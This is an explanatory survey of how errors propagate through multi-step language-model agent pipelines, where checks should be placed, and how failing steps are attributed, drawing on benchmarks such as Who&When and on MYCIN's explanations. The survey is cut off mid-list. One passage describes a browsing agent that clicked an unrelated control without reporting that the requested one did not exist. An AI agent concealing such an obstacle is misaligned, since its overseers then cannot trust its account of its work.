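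The formula therefore provides a baseline but is a poor explanation for a particular failure. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer questions about program code, notes that an agent averaging 4.8 steps, with 90 per cent accuracy at each, would succeed roughly 59 per cent of the time. The agent got 25.0 per cent right, while a rival design got 58.3 per cent. Compounding errors may be part of the reason, but the agent also got stuck in loops, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of compounding.

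False alarms can make a pipeline with checks less reliable than one without them. If each check also flags 5 per cent of correct outputs, and each needless repair makes a correct output wrong, then each step is right 94.25 per cent of the time. The ten-step pipeline then succeeds 55 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without checks.

Agents may fail to repair an error even after it has been correctly flagged. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any of them fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The sample excludes runs that a repair had saved, and no person has yet checked the annotations.

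### How a false figure becomes prose

Researchers first described errors "snowballing" within a single model's answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) found that models often followed a wrong answer with false claims to support it. GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its false claims as wrong when asked about them separately. In a pipeline, the next agent may be unable to identify such claims because it never sees the source.

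Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a pipeline of four language-model agents. The Researcher extracts figures from company filings, the Analyst calculates changes and ratios, the Writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the Researcher works only from the previous agent's text.

Their example is Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher reports $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3 per cent on the previous year, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruption, and the Reviewer approves the report, which is internally consistent. An 8.3 per cent rise to $71.2 billion implies a figure of about $65.7 billion the year before, so the cost that the Writer says rose actually fell by about 4 per cent.

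Each rewrite makes the mistake harder to check. Anyone with the filing can look up 71.2 in a few seconds. To check 8.3 per cent, they have to find figures for two years and repeat the calculation. To reject the sentence about supply chains, they first have to suspect that there was no rise to explain.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the Researcher's output across 140 questions. They raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. GPT-4o, acting as a judge with no access to the filings, then examined every agent's output. So did a program that compared numbers with reference data, including the Researcher's original output.

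| Output examined | Model judge | Matching program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most between the Researcher and the Analyst, when raw figures became calculations. It barely changed between the Writer and the Reviewer, who mostly edited. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 planted figures were found by neither detector.

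Part of the fall may simply be due to the Writer leaving out figures, since a detector cannot flag a figure that is not in the text. In a later experiment with a different model, only 65.9 per cent of the planted figures were still in the Writer's text, even though nothing had checked them.

A stronger judge catches more errors but cannot fully replace the source. On the Researcher's output, detection ranged from 51.4 per cent for Llama 3 70B to 87.0 per cent for Qwen3.5, the best model tested. The models caught 71 to 98 per cent of the false percentages but only 49 to 86 per cent of the false dollar amounts, which were more often plausible. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling. That claim is too strong for a handful of models with such different scores, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a false cost, like the misread income, can look ordinary.

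### Checks at every handoff

The main experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a check after the Reviewer, and one had a check, which the paper calls a gate, at each of the three handoffs between agents. All the checks were programs that matched numbers against reference data. When a gate found a false figure, it sent the next agent a note with a correction.

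| | No check | Final check | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The drop to 16.2 per cent is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies at all. The experiment cannot support this, because the final check could flag a false figure only after the report was finished, when no agent was left to correct it. The gap between 60.7 and 58.4 per cent is therefore presumably run-to-run variation. A fair comparison would let the final check send the report back for correction. That might work quite well, since the matching program in the earlier experiment still found 67.1 per cent of the planted figures in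 the Reviewer's output.

The gates also had an advantage that few real pipelines could match, because they compared the figures with a file of known values. A lender with a reliable file of everyone's income, for example, would not need a payslip reader. Having the known values is also why only one of the gates' 266 interventions was a mistake. That is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct figures that were flagged. A check without known values would probably do worse on both measures.

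Many repairs failed even though the right answers were available. In 87 of the 266 cases, the gate suppressed the false figure but the next agent did not carry the correction through, so the report had a gap. Singh and Pawar say these gaps caused most of the drop in rated quality, from 4.44 with the final check to 3.93 with gates. They add that the evaluator scored only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score well.

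The drop in quality may be smaller than it looks. Ratings were 0.23 lower with the gates than with no check, but the ratings of the no-check and final-check versions differ by 0.28 even though both versions wrote their reports in the same way.

### When checks miss the same errors

The gate after the Researcher caught 75.4 per cent of the planted figures, the gate after the Analyst 51.7 per cent, and the gate after the Writer 10.7 per cent. If their misses had been independent, the three gates together would have caught 89.4 per cent (1 − 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893), but they caught 76.9 per cent. The gate after the Researcher caught about 261 of the 346 figures, and the other two caught only about five that it missed.

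The likely reason is that all three gates used the same matching method, so a figure in an awkward format would tend to get past all of them. Combining different kinds of check can work better. On the Researcher's output, the model judge missed 28.0 per cent of the false figures and the matching program missed 8.1 per cent. If their misses were independent, the two would together catch 97.7 per cent, which is what they achieved. A lender adding another check should therefore choose one that fails for different reasons from the existing checks.

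Singh and Pawar use the gates' results to model an error's chance of survival as the product of its chances of escaping each gate. The escape rate rises from 24.6 per cent at the Researcher step to 48.3 per cent at the Analyst step and 89.3 per cent at the Writer step, which they take as evidence that an error is almost irreversible once it is in prose. But these rates appear to be based on all 346 planted figures, including those no longer in the text. The Researcher's output contained 96.8 per cent of the planted figures, the Analyst's 70.2 per cent and the Writer's 24.6 per cent. Of the figures still present, the gates caught roughly 78, 74 and 44 per cent. Prose does make errors harder to detect, but much less than the 89.3 per cent escape rate suggests.

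The same numbers make it less clear that the first gate should go after the Researcher. That gate flagged 75.4 per cent of the planted figures, yet 70.2 per cent were still in the Analyst's text, so at least 45 per cent were both flagged and repeated. That share fell sharply, to 24.6 per cent, only after the Analyst's output had passed through its own gate. Flagging the same error again may therefore have been useful, even though it added almost nothing to the total detected. No version of the pipeline used only the gate after the Researcher, so the effect of that gate alone on the final reports is unknown.

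### Sending work back to the level that failed

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, build the response to an error into the agent's design. They borrow the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a test of the same scope. Their version has three levels:

- The request, with a statement of what would satisfy it. An acceptance check compares the final answer with this.
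- The division of the request into subtasks. An integration check tests whether the combined results fit together as the plan assumed.
- The individual step, such as a search. A unit check tests whether the result is what the step asked for.

An ordinary program enforces every verdict, so the model cannot ignore a rejection. If a unit check fails, the agent repeats that step. If an integration check fails, the agent divides the task again and discards only the work that depended on the faulty division. Each level has a limited number of retries, after which the agent declines to answer and reports which level failed. Rules that take little compute run before any model judge, which receives only what the rules have passed.

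Afoud and Wu piloted parts of the design with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on five questions that each required four linked lookups. Each version went through the questions twice, for ten runs. The plain agent answered no questions in any run, and often repeated the same search until it hit a limit. A version with checks but no planning stage answered correctly in eight runs and declined to answer in the other two. Its second pass reproduced the first exactly, so the eight correct answers came from four of the five questions.

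The checks may not have caused the improvement, because the checked agent also had guards, simple controls that stop it from repeating an action. The guards alone might have prevented the plain agent's endless searches. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the checks and guards separately.

The pilot also gives little evidence on redoing only the failed level. The successful version treated each question as a single task, and the researchers never built the integration check. When they added planning, the agent answered in only one run in ten, partly because an error in one subtask spoiled the next. They see this as a sign that a plan needs its own check, which is plausible but not yet shown.

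### Checking a plan before writing code

Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, tested checks on software plans. Their agent writes a specification, an implementation plan and a task list before it writes any code. Before each phase, one component searches the project for relevant files and conventions. After the agent writes each document, a validator compares it with the existing project. The validator might find that the plan refers to a file that doesn't exist, relies on a library that isn't installed, or puts the tasks in an impossible order.

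The researchers tried it on 32 feature requests across five open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the code 3.51 out of 5 without these additions and 3.66 with them. Checking with the validators alone raised the score by only 0.06, to 3.57. In the paired comparison, the average time rose from 24.0 to 37.2 minutes.

A model judge scored the code produced with the additions higher, but people did not prefer it. In a blinded comparison on six tasks, they cast 19 votes for the code produced without the additions, 8 for the code produced with them and 33 for a tie. Six tasks are too few to show that the additions did harm, but the votes are a good reason not to rely on a gain of 0.15 from a model judge.

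The system also solved 58.2 per cent of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, compared with 56.5 per cent without the additions, a difference of about five issues. However, both versions went straight to writing code, so the result does not measure the effect of checking specifications, plans or task lists.

The two designs suit different errors. Spec Kit Agents can test a plan against facts outside the agent, such as whether the files it names exist. VReAct's proposed integration check is aimed at plans that name real files but are still bad. Neither study shows that checking intermediate products reliably improves the final result.

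### When an early check is worth its cost

Checking every step is expensive. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent proposed three candidate actions at each step and a verifier chose between them. With the verifier, the agent solved 76.2 per cent of its tasks instead of 75.5 per cent and needed 38.2 steps instead of 46.4, but the total cost was 2.16 times the original. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Sherlock* that a single verifier could multiply the cost of producing an output by as much as 53.2.

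A small check before a computation-heavy step can save more computation than it uses. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), which turns written problems into mathematical optimisation models, checks the model's structure before writing any code. This check uses an average of about 475 to 663 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), and the developers report that finding mistakes early reduces the total computation.

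The best place for a check depends on where errors begin as much as on cost. In the ten-step pipeline, with every step wrong 5 per cent of the time, catching and repairing 80 per cent of the errors in the first step raises the success rate only from 59.9 to 62.4 per cent, because the other nine steps can still go wrong. If a check on the final result instead caught and repaired just 10 per cent of failures, the success rate would rise to 63.9 per cent. An early check is a better choice if most errors begin in the step it covers, as they did by design in the Hallucination Snowball experiment.

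Errors often began early in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Across the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median starting point was 18 per cent of the way through. Ro and colleagues, however, deliberately introduced faults at different points in more than 100 workflows and found that faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by those in the first. Faults in the middle did the least because later steps often corrected them. With a limited budget, Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step, then the first, then those that combine the most inputs.

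These findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues studied where errors began, while Ro and colleagues measured how much damage a fault did once it occurred. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the later agents couldn't consult the filings, so they had little chance of correcting an early mistake. An early check is most valuable when the first steps are error-prone, when later steps lack the information to repair errors, or when the next step is costly or hard to undo. For example, a lender should compare the recorded income with the payslip before it sends an approval letter, even if it also reviews the completed application.

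Later steps do not always have to wait for checks. Ro and colleagues let them run while a verifier examines an earlier output. If the verifier changes that output substantially, the system discards the work based on the original and reruns those steps. This cut the average time to a fully checked result by 21.9 to 48.7 per cent on three sets of tasks. This method would not suit a step that sends a letter or makes a payment, because the system cannot take either back.

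### When every step passes and the whole is wrong

Some faults arise only from how steps combine. In one of Afoud and Wu's runs, the agent had to identify the son of an explorer, starting from Ignacio Esparza's birthplace. It found the correct birthplace but then returned the wrong navigator. The next subtask was meant to search for explorers of a region, but it received a person's name as input and returned James Cook. Every unit check passed because each result was a suitable kind of answer and appeared in a document the agent had retrieved. An integration check could have detected that the agent was using a person where the plan required a region.

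Software has the same problem when an edit passes its own tests but breaks another part of the program that relied on the old behaviour. Running the full set of tests can reveal the conflict, but it may not show whether the edit fixes the problem the user reported or only satisfies the test written for it. Somebody has to judge that from the finished program.

The lending pipeline could fail in this way even if it reads every number correctly. Suppose the reader records two weeks of pay from a payslip and another step records a month of debt payments, both correctly. Both steps pass their checks, but the debt-to-income ratio comes out about twice as high as it should be. The lender would find the mistake only by checking that the two figures cover the same period.

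## When the result is wrong, how is the failing step found?

Ehud Shapiro addressed this problem in the early 1980s with algorithmic debugging, which he developed for programs in the logic language Prolog. His debugger records every sub-computation in a run and the earlier results each one used, then prompts the programmer to judge whether particular results are right. A step is at fault if its result is wrong while all the results it used are right, because nothing the step received can explain the error.

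A clerk who knows the applicant's true income could apply this rule to the lending pipeline. The approval, the ratio of 28.9 per cent and the income of 3,600 are all wrong, but the payslip is right, so the fault lies in the payslip reader. The clerk doesn't need to know how the software works, but must judge each result against the truth, not against the step's input. If the clerk marked the ratio as right because the division was correct, the debugger would wrongly place the fault in the approval rule.

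### Six questions instead of 63

The order of the questions makes a big difference. Suppose a run has 64 steps, each using only the result before it, and the final result is wrong. Someone who checks the results in order may need 63 questions. Divide-and-query starts in the middle instead. If the middle result is wrong, the fault lies at or before that point, and if it is right, the fault lies after it. If the fault is in step 23 and spoils everything that follows, the search goes like this:

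| Step in question | Is its result right? | Steps still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | 1–32 |
| 16 | Yes | 17–32 |
| 24 | No | 17–24 |
| 20 | Yes | 21–24 |
| 22 | Yes | 23–24 |
| 23 | No | 23 |

Each answer halves the number of steps that could be the failing one, so a run of *n* steps takes about log₂ *n* questions, or about ten for 1,000 steps. Where a run branches, each of the debugger's questions covers a sub-computation that contains roughly half of the remaining steps.

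The search can miss errors that later cancel out. Suppose step 10 wrongly adds 1,000 to the income, step 20 wrongly subtracts it, and step 40 makes an unrelated mistake. The result of step 32 is right, so the debugger rules out the first half of the run and finds step 40. Repairing step 40 makes the final result right, so nobody has a reason to look for the other two faults until a case arises in which they don't cancel.

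The search also depends on a person who can judge whether a step's result is correct. Some debuggers accept "I don't know" and ask about another step, but if nobody can judge the results of steps 20 to 30, the search can't narrow the fault down within that stretch. A wrong answer does more harm because it sends the search into the wrong half. Someone who answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time will get all six right only 53 per cent of the time.

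### Correcting one component and running the rest again

A developer can also find a fault through blame by replacement, which means correcting one component's output, rerunning the rest of the pipeline and seeing whether the result improves. If the developer replaces the income of 3,600 with 2,600, the later steps produce a ratio of 40 per cent and a refusal.

However, replacing the ratio with 40 per cent also produces a refusal, even though the calculator did nothing wrong. A correct value inserted late in a pipeline hides every earlier mistake. The developer has to find the earliest step whose replacement corrects the result, or replace each output only with what that step should have produced from the input it received. Under the second method, the calculator's output stays at 28.9 per cent, so the test does not identify it as the failing step.

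Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used replacement to decide which part of an image-captioning system most needed work. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the image, and a reranker chooses the caption that fits best. Building a better version of each component to see whether it helped would have taken too long, so the researchers paid online workers to produce the output a better version might give. The workers corrected the detector's lists of objects and activities, removed clumsy or absurd captions, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The system then continued from the corrected output, and workers rated the final captions for 1,000 images.

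| Components corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Improving the reranker helped more, partly because it is the last component, so no later one can spoil a correction made there. But even a perfect reranker cannot choose a good caption if all ten candidates are bad, and for 19.2 per cent of the images most workers found none that fitted.

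Some corrections did not help on their own. When workers corrected only the detector's list of activities, 57.1 per cent of captions were satisfactory, slightly fewer than with no correction. The drop was seven images and could be due to chance, but better lists should have produced a gain. Nushi and colleagues trace the problem to the language model, which could not always make sensible captions from the corrected words and wrote phrases such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, workers removed a computer that the detector had listed by mistake. The language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely, so the new caption described a person and was worse than the original.

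A developer who tested only the activity correction might conclude that the detector's activities were fine. Finding such faults requires correcting components in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added component, from 8 for three components to 1,024 for ten. In this system, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points and correcting everything gained 29.1, so the interactions nearly cancelled out overall.

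The full set of corrections cost $1,850. The results across many images show which component was worth improving, though an engineer is unlikely to build a component as good as the workers' corrections.

### The decisive error

Researchers who study language-model agents have turned the replacement test into a definition. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would turn a failed run into a success. The steps before the mistake stay the same and the steps after it adjust. Write *Z*(*τ*) = 1 if the run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and *τ*ₜ for the run with the mistake at step *t* corrected. The mistake is decisive if

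*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*ₜ) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends largely on how the later steps adjust once it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues specify that the later steps adjust so as to be correct. Taken literally, this repairs every later mistake too, so the first mistake in a run would almost always be decisive. If the same fallible agent instead continues from the corrected step, it may fail again for another reason, and the first mistake may not be decisive. In practice, the benchmark's annotators had to judge which mistakes were most serious.

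*DeFA* (2026), a method for finding decisive errors, adds the sensible condition that a correct alternative must have been feasible at that step. In its worked example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count, which is wrong. The method identifies step 16 as the decisive error, not step 19, and the human annotators did the same.

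### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents trying to answer real-world questions. Of these runs, 126 come from teams assembled by a program and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step.

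The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could find the same agent and step. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly asked it which half of the log contained the mistake. The figures below are averaged over both kinds of team, and over trials in which GPT-4o was and was not given the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
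|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for identifying the agent at fault is right 53.5 per cent of the time. A different method is best at identifying the failing step, but its accuracy is only 14.2 per cent, barely above chance. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agent accuracy as the coarser measure because an agent usually acts many times in a run, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step.

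Repeated halving resembles divide-and-query, except that GPT-4o had to guess which half of the run contained the mistake rather than judge whether one particular result was right. After one wrong guess, the search could no longer reach the failing step. This method found the step in only 6.9 per cent of the Magentic-One runs.

The judges were more useful when the question was less exact. On the same runs, GPT-4o came within five steps of the right step 43.1 per cent of the time when it read the whole log. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures across those runs. A judge that is usually wrong about the step could therefore still help a developer decide which agent to improve.

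Part of the low score came from the instructions. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the guidance the annotators had followed. With these changes, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6 to 24 per cent in the setting where it read the whole log and was given the correct answer to the task.

### Separating the source of an error from its carriers

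A judge that reads a log may blame a step that only passed on an earlier mistake, especially as errors change form on the way. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, designed a method to separate the two. A language model carries out four stages:

1. It reads the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, and writes down what a sound run should involve. This guards against a log that is consistent with its own early mistake. The model then summarises the log at several levels of detail and lists the steps that look suspicious.
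2. It labels how each suspicious step relates to later ones. A later step might build on an error, repeat it, correct it or introduce a new one. The model drops steps that only carry an error forward and steps whose effects never reach the answer.
3. It keeps up to three candidates and considers whether each one introduced the error and whether correcting it would have produced the right answer. The earliest candidate that passes becomes the suspect.
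4. It compares the suspect with the two steps on either side, arguing for and against each, and changes its choice if a neighbour looks more likely.

On Who&When, the method found the failing step in 46.0 per cent of the short runs using MiniMax 2.5, and in 29.1 per cent of the long Magentic-One runs using DeepSeek V3.2. It identified the responsible agent in 68.0 per cent of the short runs and 73.0 per cent of the long ones. With the same models, CHIEF, an earlier method that also reconstructs causes, found the failing step in 37.3 per cent of the short runs and 10.3 per cent of the long ones.

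These results clearly improve on those from 2025, but mostly in naming the exact step. When any answer within five steps counts as correct, FALAT scored between 43.1 and 53.4 per cent on the Magentic-One runs, depending on the model. GPT-4o had already scored 43.1 per cent from a single reading of the log.

The dependency labels also contributed less than the phrase "dependency-guided search" in the method's subtitle suggests. Without them, step accuracy with GPT-5.4 Mini fell by 4.7 points on the short runs and 3.4 points (about two runs) on the long ones. Removing the layered summaries lowered it more, by 10.3 and 5.0 points. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that every stage relies on a model's judgment. That includes deciding whether a correction would have saved the run, which the method does without rerunning anything.

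Ma and colleagues rerun the failed task to test which step was at fault. Their system, DoVer, splits the log wherever the agents made a new plan and proposes a faulty step in each part. It then edits the plan or instruction at that step and restarts the agents from there, with everything earlier unchanged. This turned 18 per cent of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28 per cent on another. If the run still fails, the suspicion is refuted only if the agents followed the edited instruction. The tests confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 per cent of the suspicions. Agents vary from run to run, so one success after an edit might be luck. A careful developer would restart the run several times from the same point, with and without the edit.

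### When no single step failed

Ma and colleagues also found that quite different edits could each rescue the same run, so there may be several reasonable answers to which step failed. There may also be no single decisive step. Suppose the payslip reader records an income of 3,600 and someone has also typed the lender's limit as 46 per cent instead of 36. Correcting only the income gives a ratio of 40 per cent, which is below 46, so the lender still approves the loan. Correcting only the limit leaves the ratio at 28.9 per cent, which is below 36, so the lender still approves it. The lender refuses the loan only when both mistakes are corrected. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by defining the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would fix the result, though in practice they concentrate on single steps.

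Errors of omission are even harder to locate, because the log contains no wrong step. An agent might search, read a web page and calculate correctly, yet give an outdated answer because it never checked the page's date. Shapiro's method treats programs that fail to produce a true result separately from programs that produce a false one. An annotator who has to choose one step in an agent's log can only select a step that went ahead without the missing check, and there may be several of these.

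A planner can also divide a task badly, so that every part succeeds but the combined result is wrong. Algorithmic debugging handles this case well because it records a run as a tree. If all the parts are right, the fault lies in the step that divided and combined the work. A flat log of messages doesn't show that structure. In one Magentic-One run that Ma and colleagues describe, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem, so blaming either agent alone would be misleading.

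Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, give up the search for a single culprit and try to list all the errors in a run. They used two collections of traces in which the errors already had labels. TRAIL has 148 traces, with the type and place of each error, and MAST has 393, with only the types. Their method first learns which types of error tend to lead to which others:

1. A program counts how often one type of error comes before another and how much more common the later type is when the earlier one is present. It keeps pairs that score high enough on both.
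2. A statistical procedure removes links that add little to the explanation, which reduced the 27 links in TRAIL to 13.
3. A language model tests the remaining links by replacement. It rewrites a step to remove the earlier error and continues the reasoning from there, and a model judge checks whether the later error has disappeared.
4. A model judge reads a trace together with the links that passed, plus some strong correlations, and lists the errors it finds. If the links suggest further errors, it reads the trace again to look for them.

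The links can help a developer decide what to repair first. In TRAIL, for example, repairing formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of context. But the test keeps all tool results unchanged, so it cannot measure the harm an error does by changing what a later search returns.

The method made most judges better at naming errors. Hou and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false flags and is 100 for a perfect list. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 33.5 to 42.1 on TRAIL's general-assistant tasks and from 26.7 to 39.0 on its software tasks. Most other models improved too, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 6.8 points on the assistant tasks. The biggest gains were for planning and coordination errors. The share of these errors that the open model GPT-oss-120B found on the assistant tasks rose from 9.0 to 46.6 per cent.

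Locating the errors remained difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for naming both the type and the place of an error rose only from 13.7 to 15.3 per cent on the assistant tasks and from 1.4 to 2.0 per cent on the software tasks. Hou and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the links between types of error, which indicate what else may have gone wrong but not where. They had built the links from the same traces they tested on. When they held some traces back for testing, two models still improved by 1.9 to 12.4 points, but the held-out sets contained only 25 and 74 traces.

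### How far experts agree

All these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being right. In Who&When, each expert first labelled a third of the runs alone and was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them. The experts discussed the uncertain labels until they agreed, then reviewed one another's work. This gives each run one label but does not show how often three people working separately would have chosen the same step.

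Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs and judged the labels of 14 to be uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. Five involved poor coordination between agents, and in seven the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7 per cent of the uncertain runs and 53 per cent of the others. Doubtful labels therefore explain some of the low scores, but GPT-5 also missed nearly half of the steps that the reviewers thought were clear.

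*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark, measured how well annotators agreed before any discussion. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The score was 0.72 for the component responsible and 0.64 for the step. Like models, people find it easier to identify the component that failed than the step where it failed.

Agreement looks much lower when annotators can flag as many steps as they like. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 289 failed runs, and each marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent and only one marked 56.1 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with an alpha, partly because each extra step that only one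 expert marks lowers the share that all three marked.

In and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is legitimate. One expert may expect an agent to start by searching the web, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code, so they see different steps as mistakes. This explanation is convincing for some runs. But an expert working through a long log may also overlook an error, and the percentages don't distinguish these oversights from legitimate disagreement.

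In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them and score a model by how closely its ranking matches. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. Their experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the change in scoring, because they also used newer models than the original Who&When study.

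Models also disagree with one another. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. The valid answers were unanimous in 766 runs, about half, and two of the three models agreed in another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384. This is a reasonable way to save labour, but three models can agree on the wrong step, particularly if they all tend to choose the step where an error becomes visible.

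Two careful people might also give different answers because they are labelling different steps. Wang and colleagues labelled the origin of each failure, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure, and compared it with Who&When's decisive step. If the origin comes earlier, both labels can be right, because a later correction might still have saved the run. They count only an origin later than the decisive step as a real disagreement. A developer who wants to prevent the error needs the origin, while one who wants to add a check that catches it in time may learn more from the last point at which the run could still have recovered.

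## How can users question a step and correct it?

Suppose the clerk has traced the mistaken approval to the payslip reader. The clerk can query the pipeline for the source of the 3,600, which changes nothing, or overwrite the figure and rerun the later steps. The lender can also change a rule for later applications, or have a developer change the model inside the payslip reader. These four interaction channels differ mainly in how many cases they affect. A correction that affects more cases can prevent more mistakes, but it can also spoil more correct results.

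| Channel | What it changes | In the lending pipeline | Cases it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Nothing | "Where did the income of 3,600 come from?" | None |
| Edited output | This run | Replace 3,600 with 2,600 and rerun the later steps | This application |
| New instruction or rule | Later runs | Stop if the income doesn't equal deductions plus take-home pay | Every application the rule covers |
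| Changed model | The model itself | Retrain the payslip reader on corrected scans | Possibly every payslip |

Some definitions of correction leave out the second row. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) call a system correctable if a person can adapt it in a targeted way to ensure correct decisions, either by relabelling data or by constraining how the model learns. By that definition, letting a clerk overwrite every figure in an application would not make the system correctable, even though the applicant cares most about that application.

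### WHY and HOW

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, was one of the first systems to answer questions about its own steps. It stored its medical knowledge as if–then rules, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked for rules that could settle the identity, then for the facts those rules needed. It asked the doctor for facts it could not work out from other rules.

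The explanations grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that printed the rule in use as LISP code. The researchers realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added another, HOW.

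*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts it has already established, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for one particular family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity.

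HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, the program identifies the rule it used and gives the strength of the evidence for that conclusion (0.8) and for the alternative (0.2). When the doctor asks about the gram stain, a laboratory test, MYCIN displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

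MYCIN could answer questions about its reasoning because it kept a history tree, a record of the session arranged by goal. Each entry showed whether the program had asked the doctor or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. The explanations therefore came from the rules MYCIN had actually run. When a language model describes its own work, the description is not guaranteed to match the steps it took.

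"You said so" may be the most useful reply in the session, because it shows the doctor which facts the doctor typed in and the program didn't infer. In the lending pipeline, the clerk could ask HOW about the approval, then the ratio, then the income of 3,600. The income can be traced only to the salary box on the scan, so the clerk then has to look at the payslip.

MYCIN's answers had gaps because its rules often omitted the reasons connecting their conditions to their conclusions. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give the example of a rule for combining two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside. The rule leaves out the fact that the drugs reinforce each other against a serious infection, which an expert would know but a novice would not. Our clerk could likewise learn that the limit is 36 per cent without learning why. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* adds that MYCIN answered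 each question without reference to earlier ones, and that a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

### What users want to ask next

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, argue that a single explanation rarely satisfies a user, so a system should support follow-up questions. They list seven follow-up actions:

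- ask why the system did not reach a different conclusion
- ask for more detail, perhaps about one group of cases
- ask for the reasons, such as the training examples that had the most influence
- ask what small change to the input would change the result
- add or remove a feature in the explanation
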